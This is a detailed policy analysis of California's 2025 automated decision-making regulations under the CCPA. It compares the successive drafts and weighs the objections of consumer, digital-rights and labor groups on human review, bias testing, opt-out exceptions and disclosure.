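# Consumer, digital-rights and labor criticism of California's automated decision-making rules

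## The rules, their successive drafts and the groups that objected

California's rules on automated decision-making apply to businesses that let software decide who gets a loan, a home, a job, a place on a course or medical care. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote them under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's main privacy statute, and the agency's board adopted them on 24 July 2025. A business must warn people before it uses such software on them, explain the result if they ask and, with some exceptions, let them refuse its use. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

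The agency cut the rules back several times while drafting them. Many business groups welcomed the cuts and asked for more. Consumer organizations, digital-rights groups and unions objected that the agency had removed most of the protection against unfair and discriminatory decisions. The agency answered that the rules still cover the riskier uses. Much of the dispute is about particular words and the drafts in which the agency removed them.

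### What the statute asks for

In November 2020, Californians passed Proposition 24, a ballot measure that amended the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to write and enforce privacy rules. The agency must make regulations on 22 topics, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024).

California's Civil Code addresses automated decisions in one sentence, section 1798.185(a)(15) (reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws under *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)*, 2025). It calls for regulations "governing access and opt-out rights" where a business uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), "including profiling". A business that receives an access request must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for the person. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view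 from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called the provision "essentially a placeholder". It does not define ADMT, list the decisions covered or provide exceptions to the opt-out, so most of what the critics dispute is the agency's own drafting.

The risk assessment requirement comes from paragraph (a)(14). A business whose data processing poses a significant risk to privacy must weigh that risk against the benefits and regularly submit the assessment to the agency. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits.

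The CCPA defines a "consumer" as any natural person who is a California resident. This includes employees, job applicants and independent contractors, which is why unions took an interest in a privacy rule. A "business" is a for-profit company that takes in more than $25 million a year (a figure the agency adjusts for inflation), that buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or that earns half its revenue from selling or sharing data. This definition excludes government offices and many small employers and landlords.

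### What a business must do

The final text, the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), defines ADMT as technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. It defines a significant decision as one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must carry out a risk assessment, give a Pre-use Notice, offer an opt-out and answer access requests.

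A baker in Fresno might apply online to a large lender for a loan to buy an oven, and the lender's software might score her application and accept or refuse it without human review. It matters that she is borrowing for the shop because the CCPA exempts data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what lenders collect from people borrowing for personal purposes. The CCPA's exemptions still apply, although the agency removed its cross-references to them from the rules because it considered the exemptions clear enough already, according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

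The lender's first duty is to assess the risks of the system before switching it on. It must record the system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses, the software's logic, assumptions and limits, and how the lender will use the output. It must also identify possible harms (the regulations' examples include unlawful discrimination and lost economic opportunities) and list its safeguards. Someone with a say in whether the processing goes ahead must approve the assessment. A lender whose system was already running before 2026 has until 31 December 2027 to do this.

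The rules give the baker no right to see the assessment, and the agency will not routinely see it either. By 1 April 2028, the lender must report how many assessments it conducted in 2026 and 2027 and which categories of data they involved, and an executive must attest to this under penalty of perjury. If the agency or the state Attorney General asks for a full assessment report, the lender has 30 days to produce it.

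The lender must also give the baker a Pre-use Notice when or before it collects her data. The notice must state the specific purpose for using the software, and saying that it will help "to make a significant decision" is too vague. It must explain in plain language which kinds of data affect the output and how the output leads to a decision. It must also describe her rights to opt out and to request access, and how the lender would decide if she opted out. The lender may leave out trade secrets and may include the notice in the general privacy notice it already gives when collecting data.

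An online lender must give applicants a link to an opt-out form, and it may not require them to open an account or verify their identity first. If an applicant opts out before the automated decision-making software has processed her application, the lender may not start that processing. If the software has already processed it, the lender must stop within 15 business days and pass the instruction on to its contractors.

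The lender can avoid offering an opt-out, though, by offering an appeal. A human reviewer must then consider whatever the baker sends in, know how to interpret the software's output and have the authority to overturn the decision, and the notice must tell her how to appeal. (Two other exceptions, for hiring and admissions and for assigning work and pay, would be no use to a lender.)

If a loan applicant lets the software run and is refused, she can ask for access to information about how it was used. After verifying her identity, the lender must explain how the software processed her information to reach its output and what part the output played in the refusal. The lender may also say whether the score was the only factor and, if not, what else counted, but the regulations do not require this and list it only as an example. The lender can leave trade secrets out of this explanation too.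 The ADMT rules do not require the lender to tell her after a refusal that she can ask for an explanation.

If a loan officer instead reads the score alongside the rest of the baker's file, understands what it means and has the power to decide either way, the final rules count that as human involvement. The lender is then no longer using ADMT, and the baker gets no notice, opt-out or access under these rules. The critics' largest dispute with the agency is over whether such a review protects her.

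### From the first draft to the final text

The statute set a deadline of 1 July 2022 for the final regulations, which the CPPA missed by three years. The agency's record of the process, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, begins with an invitation for preliminary comments on 10 February 2023. A first draft of the ADMT rules followed in late 2023. In one early 17-page draft, the CPPA warned that formal rulemaking had not begun and said the text was meant "to facilitate Board discussion and public participation".

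In March 2024, before the formal proposal, the agency produced a narrower draft, and more than 20 unions and digital-rights groups objected to the narrowing. In May 2024 the agency held three public sessions on its plans, including ones in Los Angeles and Fresno. The plans were still broader than later versions. According to a CPPA fact sheet, one draft from before the formal proposal covered profiling for behavioral advertising and the use of people's data to train ADMT, and the planned exceptions to the opt-out did not apply to either.

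The agency formally proposed the rules on 22 November 2024. It planned to close comments in mid-January but extended the period to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires, and held a second hearing that day.

The largest cuts came that spring. The board discussed them at a meeting on 1 May (Charfoos, Reed and Favagehi, *CPPA Proposes Amendments to Draft Regulations on ADMTs*, 2025). Agency staff brought a text that would "significantly narrow" the definition of ADMT (WSGR Data Advisor, *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2025). The board gave more feedback and agreed to open the text for comment. The agency published it on 9 May with a list of further materials it had relied on, including Colorado's privacy rules (CPPA, *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text*, 2025).

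Comments closed on 2 June. After reading them, the agency decided against further substantive changes, so the text that critics opposed in June is now in force. The board adopted it 5–0 on 24 July. The California Office of Administrative Law, which reviews new regulations, approved it on 22 September (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and the ADMT duties begin a year later.

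The table compares the November 2024 draft, the CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), with the final text.

| Provision | November 2024 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as ADMT | Technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it, meaning that its output is a key factor for the human | Technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it because there is no human involvement |
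| Significant decisions | Lending and finance, housing, education, employment, healthcare, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services | Lending and finance, housing, education, employment, healthcare; advertising expressly excluded |
| Assigning work | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Other uses under the ADMT rules | Profiling at work, in education, in public places and for behavioral advertising; training of ADMT | None |
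| Identifying or profiling people by body, face or voice | For certain uses, the business must ensure that the system works and does not discriminate | No separate requirement |
| Exceptions to the opt-out | Security and fraud prevention; human appeal; hiring and admissions; assigning work and pay | Human appeal; hiring and admissions; assigning work and pay |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Required | Not required |
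| Risk assessments | Abridged versions go to the agency; no processing if the risks outweigh the benefits | Summary information and a sworn attestation go to the agency; restricting or prohibiting such processing is the stated "goal" |

The CPPA also removed the security and fraud exception to the opt-out, which favored consumers, though the rules no longer covered much of what the exception had applied to. The CPPA said it changed the definition of ADMT to focus on "a higher-risk use of ADMT at this time" and that it might revisit the definition later.

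It had not done so by early December 2026. The agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, spent part of the year gathering views on other possible rules, including some on employee data, for which preliminary comments closed on 20 May (CalPrivacy, *Laws and regulations*). That work could yet affect workers, but it had not become a formal proposal by the summer. On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal rulemaking on opt-out preference signals, which automatically tell a website not to sell or share a person's data. These are separate from the ADMT opt-out. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start of the ADMT duties, the same day as the deadline under Colorado's new law on automated decisions.

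### The critics and their starting points

The organizations that attacked the result in 2025 had not all wanted the same rules.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, had praised the November 2024 draft and wanted the agency to restore it. In its June comments, EPIC (2025) objected that the new definition left out tools that assist a human decision-maker, even though research shows that people rely too much on automated systems. On the day of the vote, EPIC (2025) described the initial drafts as "quite privacy-protective" and blamed lobbying by large technology companies and others for the changes. John Davisson, EPIC's litigation director, told the board that the narrowed definition was "dangerously underinclusive".

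Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns on consumer law, asked for more than a return to the November 2024 draft, which it had already found too narrow.

Unions, worker groups and civil society organizations signed a joint letter on the May 2025 draft. This labor coalition agreed with Consumer Reports that the earlier text fell short, but focused on the workplace. In the letter, which EPIC posted, the coalition described contractors on gig platforms as living under constant data collection and "algorithmic management (like robo-firings)". It protested that the ADMT rules would no longer cover the use of workers' data to train the technology, which it linked to deskilling and job loss. It also objected to the loss of specific coverage for systems that identify or profile people by their bodies. It regarded these systems, which vendors increasingly sell to employers,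 as prone to error and bias.

Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, also attacked the final rules but acknowledged that they go further than the protections in most states. The agency preferred to compare the rules with other states' protections. When the state approved the regulations, the agency's board chair, Jennifer Urban, said in the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) that Californians would continue to have "the strongest privacy protections in the country". Even if Urban was right, her claim does not address EPIC's complaint about what the agency had removed from its own draft.

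## Which decisions count as automated and significant

The agency narrowed two definitions in May 2025. One of them, the definition of ADMT, affects every kind of decision and was the chief concern in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025).

### From "key factor" to "human involvement"

The November 2024 draft extended to software that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision by supplying a "key factor" in it. The CPPA's example was a score that a human reviewer treats as a primary factor. A company that used a spreadsheet to run regressions on its best managers' data, and then promoted the junior staff who resembled them, would have been using ADMT, but a manager who used a spreadsheet to add up colleagues' evaluation scores would not.

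The final text changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the new test: a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it "uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement". Human involvement has three conditions. The reviewer must:

- "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision";
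- "review and analyze the output of the technology", together with "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision"; and
- "have the authority to make or change the decision based on their analysis".

If the reviewer fails any of these requirements, the system is still ADMT. But the test now depends on what the reviewer does instead of how much the output counts, so a scoring system can determine the outcome of nearly every case and still fall outside the rules, as long as someone properly reviews its scores.

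### Why the critics distrust human review

Critics argue that most software used in important decisions advises a person instead of acting alone, and that people defer to it or rush their reviews. They add that each business judges for itself whether its reviewers do enough, and that no one outside the business learns of that judgment in time to contest it.

Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, described employers who use software to flag the best candidates among thousands of résumés, or to analyze hours of recorded interviews, before a hiring manager looks at the recommendations. EPIC described landlords who rely on a score for each applicant. Neither group counted how many systems work this way. Agency staff estimated that only 10% of firms covered by the CCPA would have to follow the narrowed ADMT rules.

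The résumé example may be too large a concession. If the manager looks only at the flagged candidates, the software seems to have rejected the others without human involvement. The agency reasoned similarly when it refused business commenters' request to exempt the "search term software" that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants. It said the rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement.

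Gedye and colleagues relied on a 2008 law review article by Danielle Keats Citron about automation bias, people's tendency to treat a machine's recommendation as authoritative even when they suspect a malfunction. EPIC cited a 2021 study by Bogert, Schecter and Watson, who found that people relied more on algorithms than on social influence as a task became harder. This is decent evidence of a general tendency, but it doesn't establish how often a trained loan officer or letting agent would miss a bad score. Relying on an algorithm for a hard task is also sometimes sensible.

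The evidence on hurried review is more concrete. Many states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica found that the insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Documents indicated that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. In a second investigation, ProPublica found that Cigna tracked its medical directors' productivity on a dashboard and had warned at least one doctor that she would lose her job if she didn't work faster. So an employer can nominally satisfy a legal requirement for human review while making real review almost impossible.

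Gedye and colleagues also cited journalists' tests of two hiring tools. At the Bavarian news service BR24, reporters found that the startup Retorio's assessment of an applicant changed when the person put on glasses or a headscarf, or sat in front of a bookshelf. Reporters for *MIT Technology Review* found that another tool, Curious Thing, gave high marks for English to someone who had answered entirely in German. (The mark was 6 out of 9, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.)

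These tests show that the tools make mistakes, but not whether a human would catch them. A recruiter who played a few seconds of the German interview would notice the problem at once. The bookshelf's effect would be harder to notice, because a recruiter sees each candidate against only one background.

### Who checks the businesses' own judgment

The labor coalition explained the enforcement problem most fully in its letter, which EPIC posted as *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment*. An employer can "self-certify itself out of coverage", the coalition wrote, by deciding that its software doesn't replace human decision-making. The employer then has no duty under the ADMT rules to tell anyone that it uses the software, so neither the workers nor the agency can dispute that decision.

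Businesses have a reason to make that choice. An article in the National Law Review advised readers that with enough human involvement they could use these technologies and avoid "burdensome compliance activities". This is ordinary legal advice, and a company might respond by hiring competent reviewers or by overstating the competence of those it already has.

No business has had to apply California's test yet, so the nearest evidence comes from New York City. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring and promotion to obtain a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish it, and post a notice with the job listing. The law applies if the employer uses the tool's output as the only factor in a decision, as the most important factor, or to override other conclusions, including a human's.

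*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, examined how the law worked for job seekers. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and transparency notices from 13, fewer than 5% in each case. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such tool, or used one and decided that the law didn't apply. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who writes about hiring algorithms, told SHRM, a human resources association, that the low numbers didn't surprise her because employers had "such a wide discretion".

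The audits that employers did publish often revealed little. *Auditing the Audits* examined all 116 audits its authors could find up to early November 2024 and concluded that they were incomplete evaluations of bias, partly because demographic data was missing.

The city's enforcement did not make up for this. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the responsible city department and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found one. A summary of the audit on the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the department had particular trouble when employers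 didn't disclose their use of AI, and that applicants often didn't know about it.

New York's experience gives good reason to expect that some California businesses will wrongly treat themselves as exempt. It is a weaker argument for returning to the November 2024 draft. New York's law depends on how much weight the output carries, so it is closer to the old "key factor" test than to the new one, yet employers still had wide discretion. The critics partly concede this. The coalition wrote that self-certification was "already a problem in earlier drafts", and Gedye and colleagues had earlier warned that companies would read "key factor" as narrowly as they could. Restoring that test would bring many more systems under the rules, but businesses would still be the first to judge whether the rules covered them.

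### The agency's reply and the business case

The CPPA answered comments on the May 2025 draft in *FSOR Appendix B*, an appendix to its Final Statement of Reasons. It called human involvement a "clear performance-based standard", which suggests that a business must look at what its reviewers do and can't rely on their job titles. Some commenters wanted the rules to require that reviewers have enough time and resources and study a thorough description of the software's logic from its developer. The agency replied that analyzing the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". It did not adopt the requirement about the software's logic.

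The agency responded to the charge of self-certification by saying that a business using ADMT can't exempt itself, because ignoring the requirements would violate the CCPA. It added that other laws prohibit unlawful discrimination, whether or not a business uses software to discriminate.

Many business commenters supported the new definition. One argued that systems without a human in the loop may pose greater risks, and that other states' privacy laws generally cover only decisions that are fully or substantially automated. Others wanted the California Privacy Protection Agency to narrow the definition further. A commenter on the November 2024 draft argued that "automated decisionmaking" is a European term of art for decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2025, the agency responded to a similar objection by saying that the CCPA does not limit the term to such decisions.

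Careful review plausibly lowers the risk of a bad decision, but the agency's summaries of these supportive comments contain no figures on how many errors reviewers catch. The comparison also holds only if reviewers actually examine the decisions.

### One rental application, three kinds of review

Suppose a large property company in Sacramento scores applicants with its own software, using the forms and payslips they send in. (If the company bought the scores from a screening agency, the CCPA might not apply, because it exempts data processing that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates.) The software mistakes one man's biweekly payslip for a monthly one, so it counts about half his income and gives him a low score.

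The agency and its critics agree that if the company automatically refuses everyone with a low score, it is using ADMT under both the November 2024 draft and the final text. The applicant gets a notice and can ask how the software used his information, which may help him find the mistake.

Suppose an employee checks 400 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, and always follows the score. Under the November 2024 draft, the scoring tool was ADMT because the score was a key factor in the decision. It should still be ADMT under the final text if the employee only reads the score and clicks, because he hasn't analyzed the score or looked at the payslips.

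The coalition therefore misread the text when it wrote that "even a modicum of human involvement" would put a system outside the rules. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each case and did not open the files, would also have failed the test. The agency also rejected business commenters' proposal to replace the review of each result with a check that reviewers were equipped to analyze outputs "when appropriate".

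The company may still decide that it isn't using ADMT, because its employee has had training, can overrule the software and can open the payslips with one click. The agency set no minimum time for a review, and none of the three conditions requires the company to record what he did. If the company then sends a refusal that doesn't mention the score, the applicant has no reason to complain to the agency, and the agency has little reason to investigate. EPIC made this more careful version of the argument. It accepted that the agency probably didn't mean rubber-stamp reviews to count as human involvement, but predicted that businesses would claim human involvement anyway, a reasonable fear given the evidence from New York.

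Workers have slightly more protection than tenants. An employer must still carry out a risk assessment for certain automated processing based on systematic observation of job applicants, employees or contractors, and the agency declined to limit the requirement to solely automated processing. But workers have no right to see the assessment.

Finally, suppose the reviewer opens the payslips, notices the mistake and accepts the applicant. The final text doesn't treat this as ADMT, and the applicant loses little as a result. Business commenters had this kind of review in mind. But suppose the reviewer investigates the next applicant just as carefully, finds no mistake and refuses the application mainly because of the low score. The November 2024 draft would have entitled that applicant to a notice and an explanation, but the final text doesn't. Better enforcement wouldn't help, because the company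 has followed the rules. The reviewer may catch a misread payslip, but because she sees applicants one at a time, she is much less likely to notice that the software marks down a whole group of people.

### What no longer counts as a significant decision

The CPPA removed criminal justice, insurance, essential goods and services, and contractors' work assignments from the list of significant decisions, and it expressly excluded advertising. It also removed decisions that result in "access to" anything on the list. The agency gave much the same reason for each cut, saying it would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", and added that the new definition was consistent with European and Colorado privacy law.

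A significant decision must now result in the "provision or denial" of a listed good or service. EPIC objected that a business could use ADMT to price rent, insurance or healthcare so high that many people couldn't afford it, without doing a risk assessment or giving them any of the ADMT rights. The objection is strongest when software sets a separate price for each person. Neither version of the rules would cover a landlord who raises every tenant's rent by the same amount without using their personal information. People who are priced individually do seem to lose protection, although a regulator might argue that a price someone can't afford amounts to a denial. One business commenter welcomed the change because it limited the rules to decisions with a direct and material effect, and said that every comparable state privacy law used the same limit.

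Removing criminal justice from the definition of a significant decision probably matters less than EPIC suggested, because the CCPA applies to businesses, and police departments and courts were never subject to these rules. EPIC called criminal justice uses of ADMT some of the riskiest and pointed to wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, but the example in the November 2024 draft was the posting of bail bonds. Removing insurance also has a limited effect, because the CCPA doesn't apply to information that California's Insurance Code governs. No similar exemption limits the effect of removing essential goods and services. The November 2024 draft listed groceries, medicine, hygiene products and fuel, so it would have applied to a pharmacy chain whose software decided which customers to refuse.

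The advertising exclusion is related to the removal of rules on profiling for behavioral advertising, which the November 2024 draft had applied even to companies that use only data they collect themselves. Gedye and colleagues wanted consumers to be able to refuse such profiling, since the CCPA's existing opt-out covers advertising based on tracking across different companies. EPIC was more concerned with who sees an advertisement. Advertisers routinely use race, gender and income, or stand-ins such as ZIP codes, to choose who sees advertisements for jobs, housing and courses. Someone who never sees a job advertisement can't apply, but no employer has refused her anything, so a test of "provision or denial" would probably not cover her case even without the express exclusion.

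Gig work shows the change for independent contractors most clearly. The November 2024 draft gave the example of a rideshare company that used ADMT to allocate rides and set its drivers' fares and bonuses. Under the final text, the company's duties still apply if its software sets a contractor's pay or suspends him without human involvement, which includes the "robo-firings" that the coalition mentioned in its objection. The duties no longer apply when the software only chooses which driver gets which trip, although that choice affects what a driver earns. A driver who keeps getting short trips could ask how the software set the fares, but not why it assigned him those trips.

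Some business commenters wanted the agency to drop work assignment from the rules. They argued that companies such as Uber, DoorDash and Instacart assign tasks by algorithm in the normal course of business, and that the rules might also cover call center queues. The agency refused because it had determined that using ADMT to assign work to employees "presents significant risk to consumers' privacy". It explained the removal of contractors only as a way to simplify the rules for businesses, and didn't argue that the risk was lower for contractors, whom the CCPA also protects.

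## Bias testing, opt-out exceptions and disclosure

Critics also objected to changes in what a business must do when it uses ADMT for a significant decision. Gedye and colleagues argued that the November 2024 draft included several ways to bring flawed systems under scrutiny, and that the May 2025 draft removed many of them. The removed safeguards varied in strength, and some would have achieved less than the critics suggested.

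### Testing for accuracy and bias

Section 7201 of the November 2024 draft concerned software that identifies or profiles people by physical or biological features, such as the face or voice. A business that used it for a significant decision, or for extensive profiling, would have had to evaluate whether it worked as intended and did not unlawfully discriminate, and to adopt policies to ensure both. The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted the section, and the list of adopted sections in its *Notice Publication/Regulations Submission* (2025) goes from 7200 to 7220.

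Gedye and colleagues offered two cases to show why the section mattered. In one, the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 from using facial recognition for surveillance in its stores, because the company failed to take reasonable steps to reduce harm. According to the commission's complaint, employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, called the police and accused people of shoplifting in front of friends or family.

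Section 7201 would probably have applied to a system like Rite Aid's, because the November 2024 draft included profiling in public places. The final ADMT rules would not apply, because removing a suspected shoplifter from a store is not a significant decision. The store would still need a risk assessment, because the CCPA treats biometric data used to identify people as sensitive. The case also partly supports the agency, because the commission was able to punish Rite Aid under existing law. But the commission acted after employees had searched and accused people, and an earlier evaluation might have revealed the false matches.

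The other case involved 14 Uber couriers, who gave *Wired* evidence in 2021 that the company's facial identity check had failed to recognize them in their selfies. Some then lost their work or were threatened with termination. Fourteen complaints can't establish how often the check fails, or whether it fails more often for one racial group. Uber could find out by comparing results across all its couriers, which is roughly what section 7201 would have required. If Uber used such a check to dismiss California couriers without human involvement, the final rules would entitle them to a notice and an explanation, but would not require the comparison.

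The California Privacy Protection Agency said it had deleted section 7201 "to simplify implementation at this time" and would monitor the need for more protection as businesses began to comply. It did not argue that testing was useless or too expensive. Board members also said at the final vote that they could revisit the rules, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*.

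The agency will have less to monitor because it deleted a related record-keeping duty. The November 2024 draft would have required a business to state in its risk assessment whether it had evaluated its ADMT to ensure that it worked and did not discriminate against protected groups. A business could have complied by writing that it had done no evaluation, but few companies would want a regulator to find that in their files, so the duty would have put some pressure on them to test.

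The agency replied that a business must still identify the safeguards it plans to use and the harms its processing may cause, which can include inaccuracy and unlawful discrimination. The regulations mention evaluating the ADMT as one possible safeguard. But a business can write that a hiring tool might discriminate without finding out whether it does. The labor coalition also pointed out, in the letter that EPIC posted, that a business no longer has to explain how its safeguards address those harms.

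Businesses that buy their software may know little about how it works. The November 2024 draft would have required developers to give them a plain-language explanation of the technology's limitations. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed this requirement too, although a developer must still supply the facts it has that a customer needs for a risk assessment. The agency also rejected a commenter's proposal to require evaluation by independent experts, and left businesses free to consult outsiders.

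California's final rules contain no general duty to test, and the only reason the agency gave was simplicity. Restoring the testing duties would not guarantee useful tests, since the bias audits published under New York City's law were often incomplete.

### When a business can refuse an opt-out

The opt-out right matters for discrimination because it lets people avoid software they distrust without having to prove that it is biased. Section 7221(b) lets a business refuse an opt-out under exceptions for human appeals, hiring and admissions, and the assignment of work and pay.

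The agency defended the appeal exception as a solution for businesses that can involve a human only after making a decision. One commenter wanted people to keep the opt-out even where a business offered an appeal, but the agency refused, saying it would continue to monitor the market. A business commenter, by contrast, complained that having to offer an appeal to a qualified reviewer was the same as having to offer an opt-out. However, an appeal comes after the decision, so a prospective tenant who wins one may find that the landlord has already let the flat to someone else.

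The agency made the hiring exception because an opt-out may be impractical for jobs that start the same day. This doesn't explain why the exception also covers an employer that takes two months to fill a post. The agency applied its reasoning more strictly to dismissals, which business commenters also wanted to exempt. It thought a business was unlikely to fire so many people in a day that an opt-out would be unworkable.

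Under the November 2024 draft, an employer claiming the opt-out exceptions for hiring, work and pay would have had to evaluate the ADMT and adopt accuracy and nondiscrimination safeguards. It could have used the developer's evaluation if it reviewed that evaluation and adopted its own safeguards. Under the less demanding final text, the employer must use the ADMT solely for the permitted purpose, and the ADMT must work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate.

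The labor coalition objected that an employer can now "simply pronounce" that it meets these conditions. The coalition said it was hard to imagine an employer that would not claim the exception for work and pay. The California Privacy Protection Agency answered that "a business must actually comply with the regulations".

The agency is right about the law, and the new condition is in one respect stricter than the old one. An employer that tests its software carefully but misses a bias against older workers does not qualify for the exception, because the software still discriminates. A business commenter, who seems to have noticed this, asked the agency to require only "reasonable steps to verify" that the software works and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but the agency refused.

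The coalition has the better argument about enforcement. An employer that never tests its scheduling software may sincerely believe that it treats everyone fairly. The employer must tell workers in the Pre-use Notice which exception it relies on, but it need not include any evidence. A woman who gets fewer shifts than she wants can't tell from her own schedule whether the software favors men. The old condition would have given an investigator an evaluation to read, but now the investigator may have to do the first one.

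### The risk-benefit ban and what firms report

An earlier version of Section 7154 prohibited processing whose risks to consumers' privacy outweighed its benefits. Under the current version, restricting or prohibiting such processing is only the "goal" of a risk assessment. Gedye and colleagues asked whether a business that finds the risks greater than the benefits has any legal obligation to act.

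In *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations*, the employment law firm Littler interprets the rules to mean that an employer in that position may not go ahead unless it can sufficiently mitigate the risks. The California Privacy Protection Agency did not confirm this when it responded to commenters who complained about the change. It said it had revised the section to restate the statute's goal and to make the rules more readable by putting the goal and the requirements in one place. It added that it could take enforcement action against any business that broke the law.

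Littler's reading is sensible as cautious advice, and employers who follow it will behave much as they would have under the ban. But it is doubtful as an account of what the text requires, because a stated goal is not normally a prohibition. A company contesting an enforcement action could also point out that the agency had replaced an explicit prohibition with this wording.

The ban would also have had limits, because each business would have weighed the risks and benefits itself. A company that wanted to use a system could usually find that the benefits were greater, and Gedye and colleagues expected businesses to play down risks if nobody was likely to question their analysis. They proposed letting the agency demand more evidence from a business, hold a hearing and order it to restrict or stop the processing. The agency called this unnecessary because it could already enforce the law.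 But that power is harder to use against a business that acts on a bad risk-benefit judgment if the rules do not clearly prohibit doing so.

The agency will also see little of how businesses weigh risks against benefits. Businesses submit annual counts of their assessments instead of abridged versions, so the agency can learn that a company assessed five uses of ADMT, but not whether any of them treated people unfairly. A supporter of the change argued that abridged assessments would have raised confidentiality problems and given the agency more material than it could manage. That is a reasonable objection to collecting everything, but the agency could have asked for fuller reports on only the riskiest uses.

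The agency relied heavily on its power to request a full report, which it said would hold businesses accountable. One commenter found a serious gap in this power because a business must identify the benefits and privacy risks of its processing but need not include either analysis in the "risk assessment report" it gives the agency. The agency did not deny this, but replied that the report contained the necessary information "while simplifying implementation for businesses at this time". An investigator could therefore receive a complete report on a hiring tool and still not learn why the employer thought the tool's benefits justified its risks.

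Commenters also asked for public access to the assessments. The agency said that businesses submit them to the agency, not to the public, although it can use the information in a public report. California's public records law would determine whether anyone could obtain a particular document.

### Notice after a decision and trade secrets

Anyone who wants to challenge a decision must first learn that software made it. Under section 7222(k) of the November 2024 draft, a business that used ADMT to refuse, demote or dismiss someone would have had to tell that person about the right to ask for more information, as soon as feasible and within 15 business days. The agency deleted this requirement.

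Gedye and colleagues argued that people rarely use privacy rights because they don't know they have them. In a national Consumer Reports survey in September 2024, 54% of respondents did not know whether their state had a law on companies' use of personal data. Another 25% thought a law existed but did not know whether it was state or federal. Californians may be better informed than other Americans, since their state's law is older and better known. Even so, someone who has just lost a job is more likely to act on a reminder than on a notice she received when she applied.

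The notice would also have cost businesses little because, as Gedye and colleagues pointed out, they could automate it and send the same wording to many people. One business commenter called the old section burdensome because it required detailed, individual disclosures, and another called it duplicative and needlessly complex. The California Privacy Protection Agency's case for deleting the notice is especially weak. It rejected the second commenter's criticisms but said it had removed the notice anyway to simplify implementation, and it told the labor coalition that workers still receive the Pre-use Notice.

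The May 2025 draft also added trade secret exemptions to the Pre-use Notice and the access right. Gedye and colleagues said that these could "completely undercut" both. They argued that a business can describe what kinds of personal data its software uses, how it uses them and what type of output it produces without revealing its code. A large company buying a hiring tool would expect the vendor to tell it these things first. As a warning, they cited Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who used trade secrecy to justify hiding from investors and journalists that the company was using other companies' machines.

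If such basic facts are not trade secrets, the exemption should not allow a business to withhold them. The agency similarly said that businesses must still provide the required information. It also refused business requests to exempt all "confidential business information", partly because the commenters offered no standard for deciding what that meant. But a business could claim trade secret protection for too much, and a person who receives an incomplete explanation would have no way to judge the claim.

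Gedye and colleagues welcomed two changes. As they had requested in February, a Pre-use Notice must now explain how the business will make the decision if a person opts out. This helps people judge whether a human decision would be slower or rely on different information. A business that answers an access request must also disclose the outcome of the decision, which the earlier draft had left unclear. The second change helps less, because people who have lost a job or been denied a loan usually know the outcome already.

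### A worker fired by software

The coalition's example was a fast-food worker who does not know that an algorithm fired her. Suppose she works for a large chain where staff clock in with a face scan. The scanner often fails to recognize her, so the chain's software records her as absent and dismisses her without human involvement.

Under the November 2024 draft, the chain would have had to evaluate the scanner for accuracy and discrimination. Even if it had skipped the evaluation or done it badly, the worker would have received a notice within 15 business days of her dismissal. She could have asked how the software reached its result, found the false absences and asked for her job back before she had lost many weeks' wages.

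Under the final text, nobody has to test the scanner for bias. The chain must give her a Pre-use Notice, but it can include this in the general data-collection notice she may have received months earlier. She can opt out of automated dismissal unless the chain offers a human appeal. When the chain uses the software to fire her, it does not have to mention the software or remind her of her rights.

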